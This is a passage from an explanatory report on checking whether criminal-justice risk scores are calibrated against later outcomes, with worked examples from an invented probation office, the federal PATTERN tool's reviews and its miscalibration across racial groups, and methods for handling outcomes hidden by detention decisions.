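0.50 × π + 0.25 × (1 − π) = 0.325

which gives π = 0.30. The base rate has risen by a factor of 1.5, from 20% to 30%, and the share who don't reoffend has fallen by a factor of 0.875, from 80% to 70%. Each old score s then becomes

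s′ = 1.5s / (1.5s + 0.875(1 − s))

A score of 33% becomes 46%, and one of 14% becomes 22%.

The estimate of 30% is imprecise even if the assumption is true, because the number of drug misusers among 1,000 people varies by chance by about 15 either way, and sometimes by twice that. Each additional drug misuser adds four to the estimated number of reoffenders, because the two groups' rates of drug misuse differ by only 25 percentage points. Chance alone could therefore easily move the estimate to 18% or 42%. A tool that uses more facts and ranks people better would narrow the range.

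*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) proves that such estimates approach the true base rate as data accumulate if the system was calibrated in the original population and a further technical condition holds. The estimates might also converge under other conditions, but an agency that wants to rely on this guarantee must know that its tool was once calibrated, which requires someone to have compared scores with outcomes. The method therefore suits a validated tool whose caseload has since changed, but offers no such guarantee for one that was miscalibrated when it was introduced.

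The main alternative is to assume "covariate shift", which means that the mix of people has changed but people with the same characteristics reoffend as often as before. An analyst can then estimate how the tool would perform by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the present ones. In the example, this gives about 205 reoffenders instead of 300. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models that grade other models' answers, adds that the earlier data must cover everyone in the new population. Records of released prisoners, for instance, contain nobody who resembles a suspect who has not been detained, so there would be no cases to reweight. The paper treats the two kinds of shift as separate hypotheses to test, and does not conclude that the link between facts and outcomes must have changed just because one method of reweighting has failed.

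*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a recent paper on video models, gives reason for caution. It describes a signal for when a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The signal's average calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar material but 0.81 on an outside test. A label-shift estimate couldn't fix this, because it starts from the share of cases above the signal's threshold, and that threshold had gone wrong. A correction based on real outcomes helped only if the base rate had changed, and otherwise slightly reduced accuracy. Users therefore have to know the new base rate to tell whether the correction will help.

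*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) offers a correction that needs no outcome data, for systems that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its author acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate it is given. These tests used images, text and networks, and their results may not carry over to probation. But any correction made without outcomes, including one for probation, has to rely on an assumption, whatever the kind of data.

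An agency could still use the estimates as an early warning. If this year's expected reoffending under both assumptions were far from the sum of the scores, the agency would have a reason to bring forward a proper validation. But 205 and 300 aren't the lowest and highest possible numbers. If a new treatment programme has halved everyone's risk, the true number is below both.

### A defect that passes all the checks

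A formula can pass all these checks and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the invented office's software reproduces the published formula to the last digit, the inputs match the records, the monthly figures are steady, and the 225 expected reconvictions agree with the known base rate. The scores may still be too extreme, perhaps because the formula's developers fitted it to too few cases. Suppose the reconviction rate is 15% among people with a score of 10%, 20% among those at 20%, 30% among those at 35%, and 45% among those at 55%. The four groups then have 60, 60, 60 and 45 reconvictions, which add up to the predicted 225.

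An official in this office would tell the judges of 400 people that the risk is 10% when it is 15%. The office can discover this error only by waiting two years, grouping the 1,000 people by score and counting the reconvictions in each group.

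## Comparing predicted risk with what happened

An outcome check compares the scores an agency gave some years ago with what has happened to the same people since. The arithmetic is short. Most of the work and most of the mistakes come earlier, when officials decide which records to compare.

### Preparing the records

The invented office writes down what counts as an outcome before anyone has seen the results. Its tool predicts a new conviction within two years, so an arrest doesn't count. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a man who commits an offence in the 23rd month and is convicted in the 28th. The office should treat him the way the tool's developers treated such people when they fitted the percentages, because any other rule would test a different prediction from the one the tool makes.

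Next, the office lists everyone it scored in the chosen year, along with the score officials saw at the time and the software version. Recalculating the scores afterwards, as in the Dutch validation of OxRec, would test the formula but not the software that produced the original scores.

The office then asks the courts which of these people have a new conviction. In the results, a person whose record fails to match looks the same as a person with no new conviction, so it is worth looking up a few dozen people by hand. If the courts miss 5% of the reconvicted people, a true count of 225 becomes about 214. This section assumes that the matching works and that all 1,000 people were free to reoffend, and the next section deals with people whose outcomes nobody can observe.

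### The calibration table

The office groups people by score and counts. The expected number in each row is the number of people multiplied by their score.

| Score | People | Expected | Observed | Observed rate | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 24 | 6% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 30 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 35% | 200 | 70 | 44 | 22% | 0.63 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 37 | 37% | 0.67 |
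| All | 1,000 | 225 | 135 | 13.5% | 0.60 |

The last figure in the bottom row is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is 1 if the scores are right on average. Here, the number of reconvictions was only 60% of the number predicted.

Chance alone would produce some difference. If the scores are right and one person's outcome doesn't affect another's, the variance of the total is the sum of s × (1 − s) over everyone scored:

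400 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 200 × 0.35 × 0.65 + 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 154.25

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 12.4. The observed total is 90 below the expected total, a gap of more than 7 standard deviations, which chance can't plausibly explain. Outcomes aren't perfectly independent, since a police campaign can affect many people at once, but even if the true standard deviation were twice as large, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

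The observed rates still rise with each row, from 6% to 37%, and the AUC is 0.71, the same as it would have been with correct scores. But officials would have told judges that people with a 37% risk had a 55% risk.

### Calibration measures

A calibration plot graphs this table, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal, but all four of the office's points lie below it. For a tool that gives dozens of different percentages, analysts usually draw a smooth curve through the individual outcomes instead of grouping people. The plot is the most informative summary, but it's easy to read too much into its right-hand end, where a curve may depend on only a few people.

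Two numbers describe the most common patterns. They come from fitting

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score and p the actual risk. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The calibration slope is b. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, with high scores too high relative to low ones. The calibration intercept is a, usually estimated with b held at 1, and it measures whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*, call a tool weakly calibrated if the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. This level lies between the mean and moderate calibration described earlier.

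In the office's data, the intercept is −0.69, so the real odds are about half the stated ones. The slope is 0.96, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. Officials reading a vendor's report should check its sign convention. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a paper on a hospital tool, treats a positive intercept as a sign of overestimation, but in the formula above a positive intercept means that the tool underestimates risk.

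The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and observed rate, weighted by the number of people and ignoring the direction of each gap. For the office it is (16 + 30 + 26 + 18) / 1,000, or 0.09, so scores are off by nine percentage points on average. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between each person's score and their outcome, with reconviction counted as 1 and no reconviction as 0. A man with a score of 20% has a squared difference of 0.64 if he is reconvicted and 0.04 if he isn't.

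The table compares three versions of the office. The last uses the formula that passed every check in the previous section. As predicted, 225 people reoffended, but the low scores were too low and the high scores were too high.

| Measure | Scores exactly right | Scores too high | Scores too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ÷ expected | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Intercept | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
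| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.168 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The ratio and the intercept don't reveal scores that are too extreme, and the slope doesn't reveal scores that are too high overall. Even with all three, officials could miss a bend in the calibration curve, for example when the middle scores are too high and the scores at both ends are too low.

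The Brier score is the most misleading of these measures. The office with inflated scores has a better (lower) Brier score than the office with perfect ones, because fewer people there reoffended and predictions of rare events tend to get lower Brier scores. The measure is more useful for comparing predictions within the same office. In the office with inflated scores, giving everyone a score of 13.5% would have produced a Brier score of 0.117, the same as the tool's after rounding and very slightly lower before it. By this measure, the inflation cancelled out everything the office gained from the tool's ranking.

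The expected calibration error depends on how the analyst groups people. For the scores that are too extreme, it is 0.04 with four groups, 0.02 with one group above 50% and one below, and zero with everyone in a single group, because the errors then cancel. Very small groups inflate the error. Even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.02 with the office's four groups and nearly 0.07 with 50 groups of 20 people. To interpret a vendor's calibration error, an agency needs to know the number of groups and the number of people.

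*Beyond discrimination*, a commentary on a score for predicting who will benefit from electroconvulsive therapy, cites the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI as recommending at least the overall comparison, the slope and the plot. That seems a sensible minimum for a public body too. The raw table should accompany them so that anyone can recalculate the other measures.

### How many outcomes a check needs

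Suppose a small agency uses the same tool to score only 100 people, in the same proportions. It expects 22.5 reconvictions and finds 16. The gap is 1.65 standard deviations (a p-value of about 0.10), so the difference is not significant on the usual test. The agency might then describe the tool as validated in its annual report.

A range of plausible values tells the agency more than the test does. If φ is the share of people who had the outcome and n the number of people, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

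SE = √((1 − φ) / (n × φ))

and the 95% range runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by it. For the small agency SE is 0.229 and the range is 0.45 to 1.11. Its scores may be right, or they may be more than twice the true risk. The test failed to find a fault because it could hardly have found one. For the office with 1,000 people, the same calculation gives a range of 0.51 to 0.70.

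The formula also works backwards, so an agency can choose the precision it wants and calculate how many people it needs:

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

To estimate the ratio to within a factor of 1.2 with 95% confidence, an agency needs the standard error of the ratio's logarithm to be at most ln(1.2) / 1.96, or 0.093. With a base rate of 22.5%, this takes about 400 people. If the tool predicts serious harm to a child, and this happens to 1% of those scored, it takes about 11,400. An agency that scores 1,000 people a year would need more than 11 years to collect that many scores.

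Precision depends mostly on the number of outcomes. The first agency would see about 90 and the second about 114, so this level of precision takes roughly a hundred outcomes, however many people that requires. An agency that can't wait for that many could accept a factor of 1.5, which takes about 2,300 people and 23 outcomes at a 1% base rate. That would still be enough to detect a tool whose scores were twice the true risk.

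These figures apply only to the overall ratio. Estimating the slope, drawing a plot or reporting results by group takes more people. For example, the observed rate of 37% among people the office scored at 55% comes from only 100 people and is uncertain by more than nine points either way.

### Repeated checks

A tool that passes this year can become miscalibrated next year, so the office has to repeat the check. Each repeat increases the chance of at least one false alarm, as with the monthly figures. If the office tests the overall total every quarter at the usual 5% threshold, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within five years, even if the scores stay well calibrated.

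The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The malnutrition study used it when comparing groups of patients. Twenty quarterly tests would each get a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5% or less. With 250 people a quarter, the office expects 56 reconvictions and would react to 37 or fewer, or to 76 or more. It would notice a fall in the true ratio to 0.60 in about three of every four quarters, but if the average number of reconvictions fell only from 56 to 48, it would notice in about one of every 25.

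Detecting small, lasting faults requires adding up evidence over time. In a cumulative sum chart, the office takes the amount by which each quarter's outcomes fell short of the prediction, subtracts a fixed allowance for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. Suppose the allowance is 4 and the office investigates when the total reaches 20. A shortfall of 8 a quarter adds 4 each time, so the total reaches 20 in the fifth quarter. With these settings, a false alarm should occur about once in several decades. The office needs a second total to detect scores that are too low.

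Counting the two-year wait for outcomes, the alarm would come more than three years after officials first saw the wrong scores.

### PATTERN, a tool with compulsory reviews

American law requires the federal government to check a risk tool called PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, every year. The Justice Department developed it after Congress passed the First Step Act in 2018, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons began using it in January 2020. PATTERN adds points for factors such as youth, criminal history and misconduct in prison, subtracts points for completed courses, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. It has four scales, two for men and two for women. In each pair, one scale covers any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, and the other covers arrests for violence.

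The category affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, and those who remain at minimum or low risk earn another five.

#### Errors that came first

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants for the annual reviews. Its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that they found errors in the tool and postponed comparing scores with outcomes until it was repaired. The published scoring guide gave the wrong points for three items and had a wrong cut-off. The data used to set the weights also contained mistakes, such as counting every day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. When the consultants corrected the data, 37 of 60 weights changed. About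 one prisoner in ten moved to a different risk category, and 5,130 men (4.2%) moved between low and medium risk.

That was the right order, because an outcome check on a tool with known errors would soon have been out of date. The published errors also show that an earlier validation can guarantee little about the tool in use. The developers had used the correct points in their analysis, so they validated a slightly different tool from the one the prisons used.

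The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* reports a larger problem. Staff had been filling in the forms by hand, and for more than 20% of people in custody they recorded a different category from the one the Bureau's program calculated. Staff had saved only the final category digitally, not the points for each item, so the Bureau's researchers had to fetch paper files to trace the differences. The differences were most common in complicated items such as misconduct reports and courses.

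The Bureau reassessed 1,745 people because of the errors in the scoring guide and automated the scoring in August 2021. The consultants re-estimated the weights, and the department adopted the result, version 1.3, in April 2022.

#### Outcomes by category

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) follows 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The consultants excluded people who had died, people another authority was waiting to detain, and 2,424 people whose first prison classification used older rules. The Bureau was not yet using PATTERN when these people left prison, so the consultants calculated their scores afterwards from the records. The results therefore describe the formula and don't show how well the categories staff wrote on paper forms in 2020 matched later arrests.

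The headline result is the AUC, between 0.745 and 0.776 for the last assessment before release, which is good for a tool of this kind. Calibration is harder to judge because the reviews state no percentage for a given number of points. But the rates in an earlier group can serve as a prediction for a later one. For violence among men, where the cut-offs stayed the same, the reviews give these three-year rates:

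| Category | Released 2013–2015 | Released 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Low | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Medium | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| High | 35.0% | 38.7% |

At the earlier rates, 6,134 of the 35,136 men in the later group would have had a violent rearrest. The actual number was 6,655, a ratio of 1.08. If the earlier rates are treated as exact, the gap is nearly eight standard deviations, slightly more than in the invented office, whose scores were far worse. With 35,000 people, even a modest fault is statistically clear, so the ratio is a better guide to how much the fault matters. Some of the increase may come from higher scores within the "high" category, since average scores rose a little.

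#### Over- and underprediction by group

The First Step Act also requires the reviews to compare reoffending across demographic groups within the same category. The 2024 review publishes the counts, so readers can repeat the office's calculation for each group. In the next table, the predicted number for each group of men is how many would have been rearrested or returned to custody at the average rate for their category. The last column gives the review's own measure, which is how much each group's risk differs from that of white men with the same number of points.

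| Men | Predicted | Observed | Ratio | Compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,461 | 4,694 | 1.05 | – |
| Black | 7,726 | 7,377 | 0.95 | −6.6 points |
| Hispanic | 3,259 | 3,175 | 0.97 | −4.3 points |
| Native American | 782 | 1,029 | 1.32 | +12.5 points |
| Asian | 207 | 161 | 0.78 | −9.3 points |
| All | 16,436 | 16,436 | 1.00 | |

The overall ratio is 1.00 by construction, but no group has that ratio. An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would not see that the tool understates the risk of Native American men by a quarter and overstates that of Asian men by more than a quarter. Every measure in the previous tables has the same weakness unless someone calculates it separately for each group.

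The National Institute of Justice reports that PATTERN overpredicts the risk of Black and Hispanic men relative to white men, but this comparison can't show which group's scores are wrong. Measured against all men together, the tool overpredicts for Hispanic men by only about 3%, and much of their gap with white men comes from white men being rearrested more often than expected for their risk category.

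Women show a similar pattern on the general scale. At the same score, Black women's risk was 7.9 percentage points lower than white women's, Hispanic women's was 4.4 points lower, and Native American women's was 11.1 points higher. Asian women's risk was 9.9 points lower, a larger gap than for Black women, but the review classes it as not statistically significant. The sample included only 96 Asian women, 16 of whom were rearrested or returned to custody, so the lack of significance is not evidence that the tool scores them correctly.

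On the violence scale, the direction is reversed for Black men, whose risk was 4.9 points higher than that of white men with the same score. A single claim that PATTERN is too harsh or too lenient towards Black men would therefore be wrong for one of the two scales.

An average can also understate the error at an important cutoff. Among women released between 2013 and 2015, the gap between Black and white women with the same score averaged 5.8 points, but it was about ten points at the cutoff between low and medium risk, where five days of credit are at stake.

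Critics of risk tools often compare error rates instead. Among men in the 2024 review who were not rearrested or returned to custody, PATTERN had rated 41% of Black men but only 19% of white men as medium or high risk. Some such difference would remain even if the scores were perfectly calibrated for both groups. Suppose a calibrated tool gives only scores of 20% and 60%. In one group, 20 of 100 people get the higher score, and in another, 60 of 100 do. In the first group, 72 people don't reoffend, and eight of them (11%) had the higher score. In the second, 56 don't reoffend, and 24 of them (43%) had the higher score. When groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can equalise every such measure, as the 2021 review explains. Calibration within groups is still worth demanding, because without it the same score means different risks for people in different groups, but it doesn't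 settle whether the tool is fair.

#### What the government changed

The gap between Black and white men on the general scale has grown with nearly every group in the reviews. It was half a point for releases in 2013–2015, which could have been chance, then 2.1 points the following year, 3.0 the year after, and 6.6 in the 2024 review. Annual checks have revealed this trend but haven't stopped it.

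The main change that affected groups differently came in April 2022, when the attorney general raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the men's general scale from 33 points to 40. Under the old cut-offs, 71% of the Black men released in 2013–2015 were rated medium or high risk, compared with 43% of the white men. In the 2024 review, the figures were 59% and 38%. More men in both groups could earn the extra credit, and the difference between the groups shrank. But moving a cut-off does not change how points relate to rearrests, so the miscalibration remained.

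It also changed what the labels mean. The rearrest rate among men labeled "medium" risk rose from about 54% for releases in 2016–2017 to 59% for releases in 2018–2019. Someone who knew only the labels might have concluded that medium-risk men had become more dangerous.

Correcting the scores is difficult, according to the National Institute of Justice, because giving an item less weight may reduce the error for one group and increase it for another. With five groups needing different corrections, the consultants found no simple reweighting that worked. Adjusting the points by race would be mathematically easy. On the men's general scale in 2013–2015, equal predictions required subtracting 1.4 points for Black men, 3.4 for Hispanic men and 13.5 for Asian men, and adding 15.2 for Native American men. But a Native American man with 25 points would then move from low to medium risk under today's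 cut-offs and lose the extra credit because of his ethnicity. According to the review, any such solution raises constitutional questions about equal protection.

For Native Americans, the cause may be incomplete records. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest records to the national police database, so some men may have had longer criminal histories than the tool's data showed. If so, better records would help more than a statistical correction. The Bureau is also working with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconvictions instead of rearrests, which the National Institute of Justice thinks might reduce some of the differences.

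The consultants have also published *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) in a journal. Because they tested weights they had rebuilt themselves, PATTERN has had less independent scrutiny than readers might infer from the number of reports.

The reviews are also slow. The 2024 review appeared almost two years after the last person in it completed three years of follow-up. Of the men, 28.5% were rearrested or returned to custody within one year and 46.8% within three, so checking one-year rates could give a much earlier warning.

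### Recalibrating, refitting or withdrawing the tool

An agency that finds a gap between predicted risk and actual outcomes has to look for the cause before it adjusts the scores. If the software uses the wrong formula, adjusting the scores to match the outcomes would hide the mistake, and the scores would be wrong again as soon as a programmer fixed the formula. In the Dutch case, adjusting everyone's scores in the same way wouldn't have worked, because the swap raised one group's scores and lowered the other's.

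If the formula is sound but was built for a different population, recalibration may be enough. It changes the percentages and keeps the ranking. In the office with inflated scores, the intercept of −0.69 means halving the odds:

s′ = 0.5s / (0.5s + 1 − s)

The scores of 10%, 20%, 35% and 55% become 5%, 11%, 21% and 38%. The observed rates were 6%, 10%, 22% and 37%, and the remaining differences are well within what chance could produce. The office whose scores were too extreme has to correct the slope as well. Its scores become 14%, 22%, 31% and 43%, close to the observed rates of 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%.

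Recalibration changes decisions even though it keeps everyone in the same order. With cut-offs of 30% and 50%, the 100 people scored at 55% would move from "high" to "medium", and the 200 scored at 35% would move from "medium" to "low". Officials who don't know the reason may think the tool has become lenient. If the agency lowers the cut-offs to keep the old group sizes, it should tell officials, because each label will then cover a lower range of predicted risk than before.

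Refitting means estimating the individual weights again. It makes sense when the tool ranks people less accurately than it used to, when the inputs have new definitions, or when errors in different groups suggest that particular weights are wrong. It needs far more data because the agency has to estimate a dozen or more numbers instead of one or two. The consultants estimated PATTERN's weights from 150,592 releases and tested them on later ones. A small agency that refits a tool to 135 reconvictions may well replace a miscalibrated formula with one that mostly reflects chance patterns in a single year's data.

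Sometimes neither repair is worth making. If the recalibrated scores predict barely better than assigning everyone the base rate, the tool adds little except an appearance of precision, and the agency should withdraw it. The invented office's tool passes this test narrowly, as recalibration lowers its Brier score from 0.117 to 0.107. There is also a strong case for withdrawal if nobody can explain why the scores are wrong, because an adjustment that fits this year's gap may be useless next year.

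Whichever repair the agency chooses, it has to test the new scores on people whose outcomes it didn't use to calculate those scores. The office's new percentages fit its 135 reconvictions because it calculated them from those reconvictions. It could test the percentages on the people it scored the following year, whose two-year follow-up ends 12 months later.

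## When outcomes are missing or changed by the decision

The calibration table for the invented office rests on the assumption that everyone was free to reoffend. But courts and agencies often use a risk score to decide who stays free. If a judge sends a man to prison because of a high score, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended if released. If he goes home under close supervision, the supervision may be the reason he doesn't reoffend. If he does have a new offence on record, it may be there partly because of how closely officials were watching him.

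### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Lakkaraju and co-authors named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A "label" is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when the decision determines whose outcomes can be recorded. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a student advising a company that made very small loans. If a model would have refused a customer whom the loan officers had accepted, he could look up whether the customer had repaid. If the model would have accepted someone the officers had refused, he had no repayment record to check because there was no loan.

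Child-protection hotlines have the same gap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that the outcome is known only if the worker screens the call in. Each of the Allegheny tool's two predictions lacked outcomes for some families, because the county saw only what happened after it chose to investigate a report or not.

In a variant of the invented office, judges use the scores in sentencing. Of 200 people scored at 35%, the judges release 120 and send 80 to prison for the whole two years. Of the 120 released, 24 (20%) have a new conviction. The score applies to all 200 people, and those in prison may be more dangerous than those released, so the 20% rate does not show that 35% is too high.

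Without any assumption about the prisoners, the office can only calculate the lowest and highest possible reoffending rates for the whole group. If none of the 80 would have reoffended, the rate is 24/200, or 12%. If all of them would have, it is 104/200, or 52%. Scores of 15%, 35% and 50% all fall within this range, so the office can't reject any of them.

The width of this range equals the share of people detained, so the check is weakest for the people with the highest scores. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 88% of defendants were released when the tool recommended release, compared with 54% when it recommended detention. The range would be 12 percentage points wide for the first group and 46 for the second. Adding cases doesn't narrow the range, because a larger sample reduces chance variation but leaves the same share of outcomes missing.

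### How risky the detained would have to be

To narrow the range, the office has to assume something about the prisoners. If r is the rate among released people, d the share detained, and m how many times as risky the detained are as the released, then

rate if all had been released = r × (1 − d + d × m)

Here r is 20% and d is 0.4.

| Risk of the detained compared with the released | Detained who would have reoffended | Rate if all 200 had been released |
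|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 80 | 12% |
| The same | 16 | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 24 | 24% |
| Twice | 32 | 28% |
| 2.875 times | 46 | 35% |
| 4 times | 64 | 44% |
| 5 times | 80 | 52% |

If the office assumes that the prisoners are between one and two times as risky as the released people, the range is 20% to 28% and the score is too high. If it assumes they could be up to three times as risky, the range extends to 36% and the score may be right. The court records are the same in both cases, so the different conclusions come from the assumption.

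Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this kind of calculation for calibration and many other measures. They also recommend reporting the "breakdown level", the point at which a conclusion would change. Using loan records from an Australian bank, they found that a credit score looked more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones if they ignored unrecorded differences between accepted and rejected applicants. They then calculated how large those differences would have to be for the accuracy gap to disappear.

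For the office, the breakdown level is 2.875, a concrete figure that people can debate. All 200 people had the same score, so the judges would have needed information from outside the score to separate a group that reoffends at 58% from one that reoffends at 20%. That would take considerable skill. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their tool no better than at random, which is a reason to doubt that the judges here did it. But that evidence is indirect, because it comes from another court and another kind of decision.

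The lower limit, that the 80 people imprisoned pose the same risk as those released, is also an assumption. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that sentencing judges consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk. A judge may imprison an elderly man for a grave crime although he is very unlikely to commit another. If the 80 include many such men, the group could be less risky than those released, and the score would be even further off.

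Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the prisoners are exactly twice as risky as the people released, a score of 35% would be right if 25% of released people reoffended, or 30 of the 120. Chance would still produce a count of 24 or fewer about 12% of the time, so even under that assumption, one year's figures aren't strong evidence against the score. If the same pattern held for three years, with 72 reoffenders among 360 released people, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a count that low only about 2% of the time.

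### Adjusting for recorded differences

Suppose the files also show who has a fixed address, which the tool ignores. Of the 120 released people, 80 have an address and 12 of them reoffend (15%), while 40 have none and 12 of them reoffend (30%). Among the 80 prisoners, 20 have an address and 60 don't. If the prisoners would have reoffended at the same rates as released people in the same housing situation, the expected number is

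20 × 0.15 + 60 × 0.30 = 21

Adding the 24 known reoffenders gives 45 of 200, or 22.5%. This is a better estimate than 20% because it accounts for one way in which the prisoners differ. An analyst can do the same with dozens of facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which Stevenson and Doleac used a simpler version, giving prisoners the reoffending rate of released people with the same risk score.

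*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for an exact answer of this kind. Among people with the same recorded facts, release must be unrelated to whether they would reoffend, and people with every combination of recorded facts must have some chance of release. If the judge sees things that aren't in the record, the paper's method can give only a range. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of things a judge may notice that may be missing from a database.

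Outcomes can also be missing because the law bars release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. An analyst may then have no comparable released defendants from whom to estimate how these people would have behaved. The same paper argues that when decisions determine which outcomes are observed, a problem called selective labels, standard adjustments often fail even if officials use only recorded information.

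### Comparing stricter and more lenient judges

An analyst can learn from judges' disagreements about whom to detain. Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges by rota, so that chance decides who gets each case. Each judge handles 100 of the 200 people scored at 35%.

| Judge | Released | Reoffended | Rate among released | Possible rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 40 | 6 | 15% | 6% to 66% |
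| More lenient | 80 | 18 | 22.5% | 18% to 38% |

Because the cases were divided at random, both groups should have had about the same underlying risk. The more lenient judge's range therefore applies to all 200 people. It is half as wide as the original range but still includes 35%. For 35% to be right, 17 of the 20 people she detained would have had to reoffend if released.

A bolder step is to draw a line through the two judges' results. When the release rate rises from 40% to 80%, the rate among released people rises by 7.5 points. If the line continues straight, the rate for a judge who releases everyone would be 22.5 + 3.75 = 26.25%, so the score of 35% is too high. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed this approach in their work on bail, and Angelova and colleagues used it to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. The 62 judges in their data had high release rates on average,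 so the line didn't have to be extended very far.

Using their method, they found that 90% of judges did worse than the tool. If they had assumed only the best and worst possible behaviour for detained defendants, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The line depends on three assumptions. First, cases are assigned to judges by chance. Angelova and colleagues checked that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges working the same kind of shift. An office with a specialist for domestic violence cases would fail that check. Second, judges affect outcomes only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders more drug treatment, the people she releases may reoffend less because of the treatment. Third, the line keeps its shape beyond the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues got similar results from straight lines, locally fitted lines,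 and a version that extended the line only to the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else.

A different assumption about the last 20 people would reverse the conclusion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using agreement among experts to fill in missing outcomes. As *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises it, the analyst assumes that a case would have ended badly if decision-makers consistently reject it. If all 20 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have reoffended, the reoffending rate is 38%, so the score of 35% is slightly too low. This assumption might be reasonable for families whom every experienced social worker considers dangerous, but it would make no sense for defendants whom every judge must by law detain.

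Kleinberg and co-authors combined judge assignment with sensitivity analysis in a 2018 study of bail. They chose bail because judges were supposed to consider only flight and rearrest, which limits the other motives that complicate sentencing. Cases went at random to judges of differing leniency. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers tried several assumptions about what they would have done if released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, stricter judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk, not only from the next most dangerous people.

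Lakkaraju and co-authors used differences between judges to test whether a tool is better than a judge at choosing whom to release. Their method, called contraction, starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released and uses the tool's scores to remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The outcomes of everyone who remains are known, so the analyst can compare the tool's choices with the judge's. Contraction uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether people scored at 35% have the predicted outcome 35% of the time.

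Real judges differ less neatly than the two in the table, and with only 100 cases each, the difference between 15% and 22.5% could easily be due to chance. Even with 37,855 cases, Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to identify how each one performed. A small probation office could easily start assigning files by rota, but it would probably need to pool its data with other offices to have enough cases.

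### When a high score prevents the event

In the original office with inflated scores, 37 of the 100 people scored at 55% had a new conviction. An accurate score could have produced the same result. Suppose 55 of these people would have been reconvicted without intensive supervision, but the office placed all 100 under it, which prevented a third of the reconvictions. About 37 people would still have been reconvicted.

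If the office treats this as miscalibration and lowers the score to 37%, it moves these people from "high" to "medium". Officials may then stop the intensive supervision. Reconvictions would go back up to 55, and the next check would show that the new score is much too low.

The low scores in the table were also too high. Only 6% of people with a score of 10% were reconvicted, and few offices supervise such people intensively. Supervision is therefore unlikely to explain the whole table, although it may account for part of the gap at the highest scores. If only the high scores had been too high, the office would have had more reason to suspect that its own work had changed the outcomes.

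Whether such a score is wrong depends on which risk it is supposed to estimate. A judge deciding whether to order supervision needs to know the risk without it, but a manager planning next year's caseload may want the risk with the usual supervision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines the outcome for bail as what an arrestee would do if the judge released him without further conditions.

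Tool developers often can't observe that outcome either, because many people in their data were under supervision or in treatment. If they fitted the percentages to people under ordinary supervision, the scores describe risk under that supervision. The scores can stay calibrated as long as agencies keep supervising people the same way, but become misleading when someone uses them to argue that supervision is unnecessary.

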